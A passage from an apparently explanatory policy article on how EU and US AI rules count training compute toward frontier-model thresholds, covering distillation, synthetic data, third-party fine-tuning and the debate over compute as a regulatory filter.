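If the compute used to train V4's specialist teachers counted towards V4-Pro's total, ten teachers would close the gap at about 3 × 10²² FLOP each, or 0.3% of the pretraining compute.

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but it makes exceptions:

| Use of compute | Included in the total |
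|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training models whose weights go into a merged model | Yes |
| Training the teachers used in distillation | No |
| Training reward models | No |
| Safety evaluations | No |

How a developer combines specialists can therefore determine whether a model exceeds the threshold. Suppose pretraining takes 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and ten specialists take 2 × 10²³ each. If the developer averages their parameters, the counted total is 1.1 × 10²⁵. If it distils them into one student using another 3 × 10²³, the counted total is 9.3 × 10²⁴, even though the developer has used more compute. Judging by Ma and colleagues' experiments, the distilled model would probably also be better.

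The exception for teachers is hard to reconcile with another part of the guidelines, under which everything a provider develops from one pretraining run is the same model. On that view, training V4's specialists is part of training V4. However, the exception applies even when the teacher and student are the same model, so it probably covers the specialists. The guidelines don't specifically cover the student's practice answers or the teachers' scoring of them, but this compute appears to count under the general rule. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

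Rules could reasonably leave a teacher model's training compute out of its student's total. One teacher may train dozens of small students, and a 1-billion-parameter student doesn't become a frontier model because its teacher was one. But this exception can leave a lot of computation uncounted. Behemoth, the teacher of Llama 4 Maverick, had 288 billion active parameters, so its training would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP after about 6 trillion tokens. Maverick's own pretraining took less than a quarter of 10²⁵ FLOP.

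Generating synthetic data adds much less to the count. If each of the 1.2 million solutions that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote for Nano-CC had 20,000 tokens, writing them took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 1/4,000 of the compute used to pretrain V4-Flash. Generating ten solutions for every one kept would raise this to only 6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The American definitions include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but they don't mention teacher models or synthetic data. New York's original definition, published by the New York State Senate, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. That clause might not have covered a model like V4, because the text defined distillation as using a larger model to train a smaller one, and V4's specialists and student start from the same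 base model.

A company can also keep its specialist models separate. If it pretrained ten general-purpose models with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and put them behind a request router, none would reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, though together they would have used twice that amount. A narrow model may not count as general-purpose at all. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that falls outside the definition because it can only transcribe speech.

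### When another company modifies a model

Under the Commission's usual test, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For V4-Pro, a third of the pretraining compute is 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 11 trillion tokens of further training. A dense model of the same size and training length would have a far higher limit in FLOP but would reach it after the same 11 trillion tokens, so the test is equally strict for sparse and dense networks.

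The Commission treats the original provider and outside companies very differently. If DeepSeek trained V4-Pro further, using another 5% of its pretraining compute, the total would pass 10²⁵ FLOP. An outside company that did the same training would normally not become the provider of the modified model. If the outside company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the Commission sets the cutoff at a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

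The American laws have no one-third rule. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether doing so brings them within the law, and notes that later training can push a model past 10²⁶ even if its original run stayed below that.

### The argument over compute as a filter

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, training methods and architectures let newer models outperform older ones that used more compute. Models can also improve after training by using tools or reasoning for longer, which a threshold based on training compute doesn't account for.

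DeepSeek's models support her argument. Llama 3.1 405B used about four times V4-Pro's pretraining compute, yet V4-Pro is much more capable. *DeepSeek-V4* places V4-Pro only three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning. The base version of the later V4.1-Flash roughly matches V4-Pro's, and it took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain if all 16 billion active parameters processed every token. Sparsity explains only part of these gains, because the data and training methods improved too.

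Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended a more limited use of compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accepted that compute is a crude measure of risk and shouldn't determine which safeguards a model needs. But they argued that it works as a first filter, because regulators can measure it before deployment and it correlates with capability. Models above the threshold can then be examined more closely.

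Later tests can clear harmless models that a compute threshold catches, but dangerous models below the threshold never reach those tests. More efficient designs make it more likely that a dangerous model will fall below the threshold. If the 6.7-fold theoretical saving of Marin's sparse recipe held at larger scale, a sparse model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would match a dense one trained with 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The theoretical saving is the relevant one because the thresholds count operations, not running time.

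Regulators could adjust for this by using effective compute, which multiplies the compute used by the efficiency of the training method. Anthropic used it in its 2024 safety policy to decide when a new model needed fresh testing. The multiplier is hard to choose because published estimates of how much compute sparsity saves vary with the network and the amount of training compute. Developers also have an incentive to choose a low multiplier.

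Hooker recommended thresholds that change as the field develops and an index combining several measures of risk. The AI Act allows for both. A recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms improve and adding benchmarks. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk, using criteria listed by artificialintelligenceact.eu, such as its number of parameters, its training data and the kinds of input it accepts. A sparse model's total size could therefore contribute to its designation, even though it barely affects the compute estimate.

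California has less room to act on a model below its threshold. Legislators narrowed SB 53 to exclude such models, according to a California State Assembly analysis, although they acknowledged in the law's findings that these models may become dangerous. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can apply a definition before training, how simple the definition is and whether outsiders can verify it. A definition based on compute is simple and developers can apply it before training, but outsiders will struggle to verify it for closed models, whose developers don't disclose active parameters or training tokens.

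Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of individual models in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). A law might apply to any developer that spends more than a set amount on AI research. This would make it harder to escape regulation by switching to a sparse network or dividing one model into ten, and it would cover risks from models a company uses only internally. But it could miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. The American revenue tests are only a partial step toward regulating companies, because they apply only to those that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

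Regulators could keep compute as the first filter and add a simple check for models close to the threshold. For example, developers of models between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP could report results on a few standard tests of dangerous capabilities, and only those whose models scored high would face the full duties. Every sparse model in the table falls in that range. The results would also help regulators judge whether the threshold is still set at the right level.
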